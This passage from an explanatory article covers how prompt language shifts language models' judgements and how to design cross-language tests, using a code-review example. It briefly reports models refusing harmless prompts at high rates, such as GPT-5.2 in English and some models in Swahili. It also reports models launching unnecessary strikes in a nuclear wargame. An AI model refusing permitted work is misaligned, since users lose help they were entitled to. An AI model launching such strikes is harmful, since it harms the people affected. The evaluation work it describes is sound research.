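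The fourth and fifth studies compared commercial models' answers in the two languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers in the same language, without knowing which came from a Chinese prompt. For 70 questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance. In a larger test with language models as judges, the share ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same tendency with real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

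These audits show that the language of a prompt changes the answers. They don't show that state media is the reason, because Chinese text that no official has influenced may also be more favorable to China than English text is.

The sixth study put 4,941 prompts to four models about 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. Where the press was less free, the models' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the national-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or slightly less so. This is a correlation, and the countries differ in many other ways, including how much text exists in their languages. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six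 together. The main audits used models from 2024 or earlier. On their companion website, the researchers repeat the memorisation test and two of the audits with newer models.

Other research found much smaller differences between languages. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) tested 15 models on 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models gave stable enough answers to analyse, and their opinions rarely differed between languages. The researchers then trained two models towards the left or right, using only English party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages, so they did not have a separate set of opinions for each language.

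*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a model's position on a political compass by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but it usually left different ideologies in the same order. Both results are compatible with Waight and colleagues' findings. The press is fairly free in the main countries where people speak Weeber and colleagues' five languages, so state media would do little to make a model's answers differ between those languages.

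### Cultural association

A prompt's language can also suggest where the user lives and which customs apply. Someone who asks in Hindi how to plan a wedding may get advice for a wedding in India, although the question names no country. The advice would differ from the English answer even if the model applied the same standards in both languages.

For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education that mentioned no culture. Five small or medium-sized open models answered each request ten times in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers translated the non-English answers into English and asked another model which culture each one reflected. In most cases, it chose the culture associated with the original language. Some of the clues may have been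 phrasing that survived translation, but others were probably references to local life.

They also translated more than 750 factual questions about the cultures of 29 regions. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-14B, on questions about a given country varied significantly with the prompt language. As a control, they added random strings of characters to the questions. This lowered accuracy by about the same amount whichever string they used, so the language differences were larger than meaningless changes to a prompt would produce.

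The advice was also worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English. English answers translated into Hindi scored better than Hindi answers translated into English, which suggests that the grading model was not simply marking down Hindi text. Jain and Chopra attribute the lower quality to the different cultural context, but it could also come from the model writing Hindi less well, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

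Cultural associations may have affected whether Claude Sonnet launched a strike in the nuclear game. Touchent's prompt never mentioned civilians or ethics. When the strike was unnecessary, the model's reasoning included moral vocabulary in 80% of Japanese runs and 43% of English runs. Among the English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 with moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 without. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing, which has many words for the effects of the atomic bombings, links nuclear weapons more closely to their victims.

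Gemini Pro 3.1 partly fits this explanation. It launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs and every French and Portuguese run. But Claude Sonnet never launched in French either, and no model's reasoning mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, so Japan's history can't be the whole explanation. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. An association may change a close decision but have no visible effect on one that a model makes almost every time.

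Li and colleagues tested whether models follow a different morality in Chinese. They estimated how strongly considerations such as care, loyalty and equality affected each model's verdicts. The ranking of these considerations stayed similar across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, but the models' overall severity changed. Telling the models to answer in Chinese while applying English moral standards weakened the language effect without removing it. The language therefore seems to change the models' threshold for a harsh verdict more than the values they apply.

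### Uneven ability

Models are often trained on much less text in other languages than in English. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Multilinguality* that English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and 31.3% of the training text for BLOOM, a more balanced model.

Tokenisation, which cuts text into tokens, can add to the disadvantage. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in another language may become several fragments that the model has to piece together. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) found that small models used their first few stages of processing to reassemble Arabic words, even though their token vocabulary was built from equal amounts of text in five languages.

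Weaker comprehension can look like a change of opinion. Suppose a model misunderstands a share m of cases and falls back on a default answer. If it flags a share r of the cases it understands and a share g of the others, then

observed flag rate = (1 − m)r + mg

Suppose a model understands every file in English and flags 80% of flawed files and 5% of sound ones. In another language, it misunderstands a quarter of the files and flags 20% of those, whether or not they contain a flaw. It then flags 65% of flawed files and about 9% of sound ones. With equal numbers of each, the total share flagged falls from 42.5% to about 37%. The model applies the same standard in both languages to the files it understands, but the drop makes it look more lenient. A tester can detect the misunderstanding from the extra false alarms. Opinion questions have no false alarms to count, so a tester would have to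 check comprehension separately, for example by asking factual questions about the same text.

The effect may also depend on how much reasoning a task requires. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) compared models' reasoning in English and other languages. On exam questions that needed only short reasoning, models did about as well in well-represented languages as in English, and models with 32 billion parameters did better in Chinese and French. On competition mathematics, which needed long reasoning, models still did clearly better in English. A model might therefore judge a short function equally well in two languages but do worse in one of them on an audit that requires following data through many files.

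### Uneven post-training

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings that compare answers. This stage, called post-training, teaches the model when to refuse, when to add a warning and how readily to raise an alarm. If most of the examples are in English, the model may not apply what it learned equally in other languages.

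How well training transfers to another language seems to depend on the language. The training that Weeber and colleagues did in English worked almost as well in four other European languages, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that safety training carried over less reliably to the languages with the least support.

Post-training can also create a gap between languages. Jain and Chopra tested two models built from Mistral Small, Sarvam-M and Magistral. Sarvam-M, which its developer adapted for India, answered best in English and Hindi, while Magistral answered best in English, Chinese and Portuguese. This difference probably comes from their later training.

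English post-training does not necessarily undo what a model learned earlier. In the Llama 2 experiment, every copy was trained on the Chinese documents and then given the same English instruction-following training, and the political slant remained. The English training was not intended to change political views, so more targeted training might have had a greater effect.

A developer could also deliberately set different rules for each language. It could teach the model to refuse certain questions only in Chinese, add instructions that apply to Chinese conversations, or run a filter that blocks particular Chinese words. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused more often when prompted in Chinese. Such a policy could explain this, but so could training that transferred poorly to English. An outside tester usually can't tell a deliberate rule from an accident from the answers alone.

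Comparing a model's answers across languages can also miss a slant that the model has in every language. When Waight and colleagues compared only answers in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of prompts. The prompt language can't explain that difference, because it was the same for both models.

### Where a verdict can diverge inside a model

A model passes every token through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. Researchers look in these layers for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as the idea of smallness or the use of French.

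Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features, including those for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages. Other features were specific to each language and helped produce the right word for "large". When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question was asked. When they replaced the language-specific features, the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

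These interventions show that the model used a shared mechanism for this question. The method is less informative about models in general, because it gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The amount of sharing also varies between models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

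Languages usually share the most features in the middle layers, while the last layers specialise in producing words in a particular language. Harrasse and colleagues found this pattern in small models whether English made up 90%, 20% or none of the training text, so it doesn't depend on English being dominant. Researchers disagree more about the early layers. Harrasse and colleagues found mostly language-specific features there, but *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many widely shared ones in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B.

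A model can reach the right answer in its middle layers and still give the wrong one. Wang and colleagues asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. "Ottawa" was the leading candidate in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Across 2,619 facts, the model failed mainly when switching from concepts shared between languages to the words of one language. A method that bypassed the final layers improved accuracy and consistency between languages, which supports this diagnosis. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a similar case, where a model retrieved "London" but failed to produce the Spanish "Londres". In other cases, according to *Paths Not Taken* (2025), the model never finds the correct answer at the intermediate stage.

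These experiments tested facts and single words, mostly in small models, but they suggest where a model's verdict on code could start to differ between languages. In the early layers, the model may misread a Chinese instruction. In the middle layers, the language may activate associations that change how serious a problem seems. In the last layers, the model may turn the same internal assessment into the word "suspicious" more readily in English than in Chinese.

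Written reasoning can magnify a small difference between languages, just as it magnifies rounding differences. Li and colleagues kept the language of each dilemma the same and switched only the language of the reasoning, which reversed 19.3% of verdicts. In the quarter of cases where the two pieces of reasoning were most alike, the switch reversed only 2.9% of verdicts, so most reversals came with different reasoning.

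### Which tests can tell the causes apart?

Each cause predicts a different pattern of results:

| Cause | Where the gap should be largest | If the model reasons in English | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Subjects that writers in the two languages treat differently | The gap should shrink | Check whether models from different companies shift the same way |
| Cultural association | Questions that leave the setting open | The gap should shrink, but answers about local customs may get worse | State the same country and setting in every prompt |
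| Uneven ability | Long or difficult cases in languages with little training text | Accuracy should rise | Check whether more capable models have a smaller gap |
| Uneven post-training | Refusals, warnings and close calls | The gap should shrink if the model learned its caution in English | Compare the model before and after post-training |

Reasoning in English could shrink the gap under any of these explanations, so the change in accuracy is more informative than the change in the gap. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites research in which making models reason in the prompt's language lowered accuracy on difficult reasoning tasks but raised it on cultural ones. *x1* (2026) found that larger models had smaller language gaps in mathematics, but reasoning in a culture's own language still helped on questions about that culture. If English reasoning makes a model more accurate, weak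 ability in the other language is a likely cause of the gap, but if it makes answers about local customs worse, the other language was probably giving the model useful cultural knowledge.

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) supports the first of these interpretations. It found that training models to reason in English could partly make up for weaker reasoning in other languages.

A tester has to read the reasoning to check that the model used the intended language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that models sometimes slip back into English or Chinese partway through, and two of the models that Li and colleagues tried did not reason in Chinese at all. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as English reasoning, and shorter reasoning tended to come with more lenient verdicts. Some of the apparent effect of language may therefore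 come from the shorter reasoning.

Comparing models also helps identify the cause. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found similar shifts in political writing across models from several companies. Training text that the companies have in common explains such shifts more easily than one developer's rules do.

If the engineer's model misses more flaws in Chinese, the engineer could first check the false alarms, which help to distinguish weaker ability from a higher threshold. If the threshold is higher in Chinese, the engineer could state the setting and the standard of evidence in both languages, for example that the code handles hospital records and that even a minor leak matters. If this closes the gap, the model was probably assuming different circumstances or a different standard in Chinese. If the gap remains, post-training is one possible cause, and the engineer could look for the same gap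 in a version of the model from before that stage. Developers of some open models publish such versions, but companies that sell access to closed models generally do not.

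## How can an experiment isolate the effect of language?

To find out whether Chinese prompts make a model miss more flaws, the engineer needs to compare results from two conditions that differ only in language. This is hard to arrange because a translated prompt also has different wording and length, and may set a slightly different standard. The model may also answer in another language or refuse more often. The engineer has to hold each of these factors constant or measure it separately.

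### Choosing the files

Suppose the engineer uses 200 files, half of them flawed and half sound, so the test can measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Ideally, each sound file is a repaired copy of a flawed one, so the two differ only in the flaw and have almost the same length, subject and style. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* used a similar method to test LLM judges on support conversations. In each group of constructed cases, the helper's lines stayed the same and one sentence from the client changed.

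The files should come from many projects, because flaws in a single application share its quirks. Most should be of middling difficulty, since a file that the model flags in every run can't show a difference between languages. The engineer should use a different model to judge difficulty. Keeping only files that the tested model got right in an English trial would favour English, because it would exclude files that the model judges correctly only in Chinese.

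### Writing prompts that mean the same thing

Testers usually write a prompt in English and translate it, which can leave the other version stiff or unidiomatic. They can instead write both versions from one specification. For the code review, the specification might require the model to report any flaw an attacker could exploit, ignore style, and flag a file if a flaw is more likely than not. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote the English and Chinese tasks for *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* this way, using writers with native-level command of both languages. They had no such writer for Spanish, so they relied on GPT-5.4 and Google Translate, which they list as a limitation.

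A second translator can then translate the prompt without seeing the first version, and any disagreement between the two points to ambiguous phrases. Another check is back-translation, which means translating the Chinese prompt back into English and comparing the result with the original. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, automated this for 600 questions in 12 languages. For each question and language, they generated 32 translations, translated each one back into English four times, and used software to score how close the results were in meaning to the original. From the five translations with the highest average scores, they chose the one whose scores varied least.

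A back-translation can contain errors even when the original translation is good. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, two models translated 96 grading criteria back, and three of the mismatches appeared in only one model's output. A good back-translation can also hide a problem, because a translator may smooth an awkward Chinese sentence into natural English. Software can catch missing text and changed numbers, but people have to judge whether two prompts sound equally strict. The engineer could ask several bilingual colleagues how much evidence they would need before flagging a file under each version, without telling them the results.

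Even an accurate translation can be harder for a model to apply. One Korean criterion in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but still ruled that the criterion was violated. It gave the right verdict when the criterion was in English and when it was worded positively in Korean. Short, positive instructions avoid this problem.

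### When a wording looks like a language

If the engineer uses one English prompt and one Chinese prompt, any effect of either prompt's particular wording will look like an effect of language. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* found that switching a criterion between Korean and English flipped 10.8% to 15.7% of verdicts, depending on its grammatical form, while rewording a criterion within one language, without changing its meaning, flipped 11.0% to 14.9%. A tester who measured only the switch between languages would therefore probably overestimate the effect of language. The rewordings deliberately added negatives and exceptions, though, so ordinary paraphrases might have less effect.

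*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) shows how much this can alter a conclusion. The researchers gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model answered the official English, Spanish and French versions four times at temperature 0.5, with each statement in a separate conversation.

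The models stayed left of centre in all three languages, but their positions changed with the language. GPT-3.5's economic score, where lower means further left, was −5.65 in English, −3.53 in Spanish and −0.87 in French. To check whether a few statements caused the shifts, the researchers recalculated each one 10,000 times with randomly resampled statements. For 13 of the 30 shifts between languages, the range of recalculated values excluded zero.

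The official translations might have changed the meaning of some statements. Before looking at any answers, the researchers compared the Spanish and English versions and marked ten statements whose meaning seemed to differ. Leaving these out did not reverse any of the robust shifts between Spanish and English. They also used the translation program DeepL to produce new Spanish and French versions, and 12 of the 13 robust shifts remained.

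The results were less stable when they reworded the questionnaires. DeepL translated each version into German and back, which changed the wording of 53 English statements, 57 Spanish ones and 59 French ones. This table gives the economic score in Spanish minus the score in English:

| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Both versions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
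| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

With the official wording, Spanish prompts appeared to move GPT-3.5 to the right and leave three other models almost unchanged. GPT-3.5's shift disappeared with the new wording, and the other four models all moved left.

The English wording probably explains much of this. Rewording the English statements moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, whereas switching between the official English and Spanish versions moved scores by only 0.8 points on average. When the English score moves right, an unchanged Spanish score looks further left. The researchers could not have detected this problem with the DeepL translations, because they compared them with the original English answers. Experiments therefore need paraphrases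 in both the language under test and the language it is compared with.

Other shifts were more consistent. GPT-3.5 scored 2.6 to 5.6 points further right in French than in English in every version of the questionnaire. The reworded versions ran in separate sessions, so some of the change may come from the models or servers, and translating questions into German and back can change their meaning as well as their wording. The study is good evidence that language affects these models' answers, but it doesn't reliably establish the size or direction of any one model's shift.

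### How many wordings are enough?

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, treat a prompt as one draw from all the prompts that mean the same thing. A model then has an average score over these wordings and a variance around it, and a test should estimate both. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error and level of confidence. They suggest an error of at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90% confidence.
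2. Decide which changes preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases or different spacing.
3. Run one inexpensive model on many wordings, for example 100. Draw random groups of 1, 2, 3 and more wordings from these results, and find the smallest group size whose average and variance almost always fall within the acceptable error of the figures for all 100.
4. Test every model on that number of randomly chosen wordings, and report the spread of scores as well as the average.

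In tests of five models on three benchmarks, the models' score ranges often overlapped so much that a carefully chosen wording could have put a different model first. The number of wordings needed depended on the model and the benchmark. The method also underestimates error because it treats the 100 wordings as if they were all the possible ones. A group of all 100 would have no error by this measure, however unrepresentative those wordings were.

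Lior and colleagues designed the method to compare models, but the engineer can use it to compare languages by sampling wordings separately in each. If scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of s in both languages, and the test uses w wordings per language, then the choice of wordings alone gives the difference between languages a standard error of

s × √(2/w)

If s is 4 percentage points, this error is 5.7 points with one wording, 2.5 with five and 1.8 with ten. Running a single wording thousands of times would not reduce the 5.7-point error. The wordings in each language should be independent, because five Chinese translations of one English sentence may all keep its emphasis.

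The form of the question also needs to vary. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a study of judgements in several languages, found that naming a different term in the question changed 27% of answers when models had to choose a label, but only 8% when they replied in a free-form sentence. Half the wordings in each language could therefore ask whether a file is unsafe, and the other half whether it is safe.

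### Changing one language at a time

In the code review, the engineer can control the language of the instruction, the comments in the code and the answer. A crossed design tests every combination of these, so using English and Chinese gives eight combinations, called cells. The code stays the same in every cell, including variable names and any text the program displays. For the comments, the engineer can follow *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation*, which translated existing comments instead of having models write new ones in each language, since new comments might differ in content.

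The hit rates in this table are invented:

| Cell | Instruction | Comments | Answer | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | English | English | 80% |
| 2 | English | English | Chinese | 74% |
| 3 | English | Chinese | English | 78% |
| 4 | English | Chinese | Chinese | 72% |
| 5 | Chinese | English | English | 76% |
| 6 | Chinese | English | Chinese | 70% |
| 7 | Chinese | Chinese | English | 74% |
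| 8 | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | 68% |

Each language's effect comes from comparing two halves of the table:

| What the contrast measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Chinese instruction | Average of cells 5, 6, 7, 8 minus average of 1, 2, 3, 4 | −4 points |
| Effect of Chinese comments | Average of cells 3, 4, 7, 8 minus average of 1, 2, 5, 6 | −2 points |
| Effect of a Chinese answer | Average of cells 2, 4, 6, 8 minus average of 1, 3, 5, 7 | −6 points |
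| Whether the instruction matters more when the answer is in Chinese | Instruction effect in cells 2, 4, 6, 8 minus instruction effect in cells 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 points |

The engineer would repeat these calculations with the false-alarm rates, to distinguish a change of ability from a change of threshold.

A simpler test would compare only cell 1, where everything is in English, with cell 8, where everything is in Chinese. It would find a drop of 12 points but could not say where it came from, because

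total difference = instruction effect + comment effect + answer effect + effects of particular combinations

A single measurement can't separate the effect of the instruction's language from that of the material's. The same 12-point difference could come entirely from the instruction, and two opposite effects of 10 points could cancel out. Xu and Hu translated the instruction and the material together, so their results show what a user working wholly in Chinese would experience, but not which of the two changed the model's judgement. That may be enough to decide whether to offer a tool in Chinese, but fixing the tool requires knowing the separate effects.

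Effects of particular combinations can be large. The experiment by Nguyen and Tieu with English and Norwegian produced these average answer lengths:

| | Answer in English | Answer in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 428 words | 204 words |
| Prompt in Norwegian | 268 words | 345 words |

Models gave longer answers when the prompt and answer were in the same language. Compared with using English for both, switching only the prompt to Norwegian shortened answers by an average of 160 words, and switching only the answer to Norwegian shortened them by 224. If these effects added up, answers would average 44 words when both were in Norwegian, but they averaged 345.

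Part of this pattern may come from a flaw in the design. The prompts in the two mixed cells began with an instruction such as "answer in Norwegian", but those in the other two cells had none. Nguyen and Tieu point out that their comparison therefore mixes the effect of language with the effect of being told which language to use. The engineer should name the answer language in all eight cells.

The answer language may hardly matter if the model replies only "yes" or "no", because the reply is so short. The engineer could instead ask for a brief explanation in the chosen language, followed by a 1 for flagged or a 0 for not flagged. The explanation can influence the verdict because it comes first, and software can easily read the verdict because every cell uses the same two digits.

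Zhan and colleagues tested 20 models on 90 short tasks in each of the 27 possible combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the material and the answer. Changing the answer language moved the average success rate by up to 11.3 percentage points, compared with up to 2.9 for the language of the material and 1.8 for that of the instruction. The answer language mattered most partly because a successful answer needed the right language and format as well as the right meaning. But it also had the largest effect on meaning alone, at up to 9.1 points. The tasks included recognising irony and finding the latest version of a deadline, so the ranking may differ for code review.

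### Working in a language or imitating a speaker

It would be cheaper to keep everything in English and tell the model to answer as a native Chinese speaker. Won and Hu tested whether this shortcut gives the same results as using the language itself. They took 600 questions from an online forum about problems with colleagues, friends, partners and relatives, and tested eight models in English and 12 other languages. In one part of the study, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation. This table gives the share of answers that chose confrontation:

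| Condition | Chose confrontation |
|---|---|
| Original English question | 34.1% |
| Question translated, then translated back into English | 35.4% |
| Question in the other language, answer in English | 30.1% |
| Question and answer in the other language | 28.8% |
| English question, with the model told it is a native speaker of the other language | 32.3% |

Working in the other language lowered the rate by 5.3 points, while the persona lowered it by only 1.8. The persona's effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation in 19.3% of cases when it worked in the other languages and in 30.4% when it used the personas. In free-form advice, answers with a persona sounded warmer but gave less practical guidance.

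When questions were translated and then translated back, the rate was slightly higher than for the original questions, so translation errors don't explain the fall. When the model read the question in another language but answered in English, the rate fell by 4.0 points, so most of the effect came from the language of the question. The multiple-choice instruction was in English in every condition, which may have weakened the effect of the answer language.

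Won and Hu tested two other descriptions of the native speaker on two of the models, and both still produced more confrontation than working in the language did. They also repeated the analysis using only the closest translations, which kept 56% of the question-language pairs overall and 23% for Japanese, the lowest share. The persona had produced more confrontation in most of the 12 languages, and the direction of the difference stayed the same in all 12. No native speakers judged the advice, so the study can't show which version is closer to what real speakers would recommend.

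An engineer who tells a model in English to review code "as a Chinese developer" is not testing Chinese prompts. A back-translation condition, in which the English instruction is translated into Chinese and then back into English, is still worth using. If the back-translated instruction gives the same results as the original, lost meaning is less likely to explain a difference between the languages.

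### Measuring noise in each language

The engineer needs a repeat baseline, made by running the same prompts several times in one language, to know how many verdicts would differ between English and Chinese even if language had no effect. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four LLM judges ten times on the same comparisons, with the temperature at 0 and an unchanged model version. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. A flip rate of 8% between languages would therefore be strong evidence of a language effect for Claude Haiku 4.5, but no evidence of one for the least stable judge. Ayyagari recommends at least five repeat runs.

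Each language needs its own baseline, because a model's answers can vary more between runs in one language than in another. In the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the variance of GPT-3.5's economic score between runs was 0.08 in English, 0.49 in Spanish and 0.76 in French. For Qwen-2.5, the variance was highest in English. These estimates are rough because each is based on only four runs.

The baselines can be subtracted exactly. Let p(English) and p(Chinese) again be the probabilities that the model flags a given file. Two independent English runs disagree with probability 2 × p(English) × (1 − p(English)), and the same formula applies to Chinese. Averaged over the files, this gives

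flip rate between languages − average of the two repeat baselines = average of (p(Chinese) − p(English))²

Suppose 18% of verdicts differ between the languages, while the repeat baselines are 10% in English and 16% in Chinese. Subtracting the average baseline of 13% leaves 5%. The square root of 0.05 is about 0.22, so the probability of a flag typically differs by about 22 points on a file. If the engineer had used only the English baseline, the subtraction would have been too small and the estimate would have been 28 points. The estimate doesn't show the direction of the differences, and it includes any effect of the particular wordings.

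### Other controls

The test should include neutral items, where language ought to make no difference. The engineer could add a few files with obvious flaws, a few that only print a greeting, and simple questions such as how many functions a file contains. If the model does worse on these in Chinese, it may be misreading the prompt or the required format, so a gap on the difficult files would be weak evidence that language changes its judgement of security.

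A third language helps show whether Chinese or English is the unusual one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ranked their five models on the social axis, which gives ten pairs to compare. Switching from English to Spanish reversed the order of four pairs and switching to French reversed five, but the Spanish and French rankings differed on only one. A tester with just English and French might have concluded that French was the unusual one. Adding a third language to all three factors would raise the number of cells from 8 to 27, so the engineer could instead add just one cell, with a Spanish instruction, English comments and English answers.

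The engineer should mix the runs from all cells in random order. If the English runs were all on Monday and the Chinese ones on Friday, a model update in between would look like a language effect. The engineer should also request a fixed version of the model, record the version the provider reports for every run, and start a new conversation for each file. Settings such as temperature and the amount of reasoning should be the same throughout.

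Identical settings can put one language at a disadvantage. Nguyen and Tieu limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer, but Norwegian takes more tokens than English to say the same thing. Of the 110 answers that seemed to break off early, 77 were in Norwegian. The limit should be high enough for the longest answer in any language.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model sometimes refuses to judge a file, or gives an answer that the scoring software can't read. Many testers drop such runs, which can hide a gap between languages. Suppose the model judges 100 flawed files:

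| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Passed as sound | 20 | 15 |
| Refused | 0 | 25 |
| Hit rate without the refusals | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate over all 100 files | 80% | 60% |

If the engineer drops the refusals, the two languages look equally good, although the Chinese version caught 20 fewer flaws.

Dropping refusals can also create a false gap between languages. Suppose the model would give each file the same verdict in both languages, but in Chinese it refuses to discuss the 30 most obviously malicious files, all of which it flags in English. Its hit rate in Chinese is then 50 out of 70, or 71%, compared with 80 out of 100, or 80%, in English. The model seems worse in Chinese only because the easiest files are missing. Comparing the same 70 files in both languages would remove the gap.

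Real tests have produced gaps of this kind. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums in the country's four national languages. Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of them in German and 82% in Romansh, but it had refused 42% of the Romansh questions. If every refusal counted as a no, the Romansh figure would be about 48%, and if every refusal counted as a yes, it would be about 90%. Mistral was more inclined to vote yes in Romansh under any assumption, but the gap could be anywhere from 31 to 73 points. The engineer can calculate the same limits for any flag rate:

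lowest possible rate = flags / all runs

highest possible rate = (flags + missing verdicts) / all runs

Refusals can be more common in the language with more training text or in the one with less. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 harmless sentence-completion prompts in English and none in Swahili. Of these, 104 concerned race or ethnicity, so excluding refusals would leave the English results with less material on that subject. In *PowerBench* (2026), one model refused 86% of requests in Swahili and 8% in English, and another refused 48% in Swahili and 18% in English. *PowerBench* left both models out of its main comparison of languages, then repeated the analysis with only their Swahili answers removed.

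Vague answers cause a similar problem. *Location Not Found* (2026) measured how often models assume that a question is about the United States. A model that gives no concrete answer can't give the American one, so vagueness lowers its bias score. The share of answers containing nothing the scoring model could use ranged from 11.3% in English to 27.8% in Hebrew, and the researchers recalculated the score without those answers.

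Nguyen and Tieu took the strictest approach. If a model refused a question in any cell, they removed that question from all four cells for that model. This makes the cells comparable but doesn't measure the refusals themselves, all 26 of which came in response to Norwegian prompts. *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* (2025) reported refusals as a separate result, counting the questions that a model refused in both languages, in only one or in neither.

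Testers can prevent many unreadable answers by making the model fill in a fixed field. When Ayyagari let Gemini 2.5 Pro write its verdict as free text, software could not read about 24% of the verdicts, so the main experiment used a fixed field instead. If some answers are still unreadable, testers should retry them the same number of times in every language.

### A protocol for the code review

A tester who sees the results first can, without meaning to, choose the wording, exclusion rule or contrast that produces the most striking gap. For *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, the researchers published their hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules 12 minutes before sending the first request. They later added a rule for resending requests that failed because of a server error, and said so. They also reported that two of their four hypotheses had failed. The engineer could do the same with this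 plan:

1. Collect 100 flawed files and 100 repaired versions from many projects, and have a second person check every label.
2. Write a specification of the task, then five wordings of the instruction in each language. Check them by independent translation, back-translation and bilingual reviewers.
3. Translate the comments and leave the rest of the code unchanged.
4. Set up the eight cells. Add one cell with a third instruction language and one with a back-translated English instruction.
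5. Add the neutral items, and test the answer format and length limit on files that are not part of the experiment.
6. Before the main test, publish a dated plan that states the model version and settings, the wordings, the number of runs, the main contrast, the smallest difference that would matter, and the rules for retries, refusals and unreadable answers.
7. Run every file twice with every wording in every cell, in random order. With 200 files and ten cells, this takes 20,000 runs, plus those for the neutral items.
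8. For each cell, report the hit rate, false-alarm rate, repeat baseline, refusals and unreadable answers, and show how far the results vary between wordings.
9. Calculate the planned contrasts first, and label anything else as exploratory.

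## Which statistics show that a difference is systematic?

In the earlier example, a model flagged 160 of 200 flawed files when prompted in English and 142 when prompted in Chinese, or 80% against 71%. Before blaming the language, the engineer needs to know how often chance alone would produce a gap of 9 points. The model judged the same files in both languages, so the engineer can compare the verdicts file by file. Suppose the counts are:

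| | Flagged in Chinese | Not flagged in Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in English | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Not flagged in English | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

### The 42 disagreements

The 158 files with matching verdicts affect both totals equally, so the whole gap comes from the other 42. The model flagged 30 of these only in English and 12 only in Chinese. If language had no overall effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the split is from even. If b and c are the two counts of disagreements, then

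McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 7.7

If language had no overall effect, the probability of a statistic at least this large would be about 0.0055, or once in 180 tests. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that language has no effect, because it is calculated by assuming that language has no effect.

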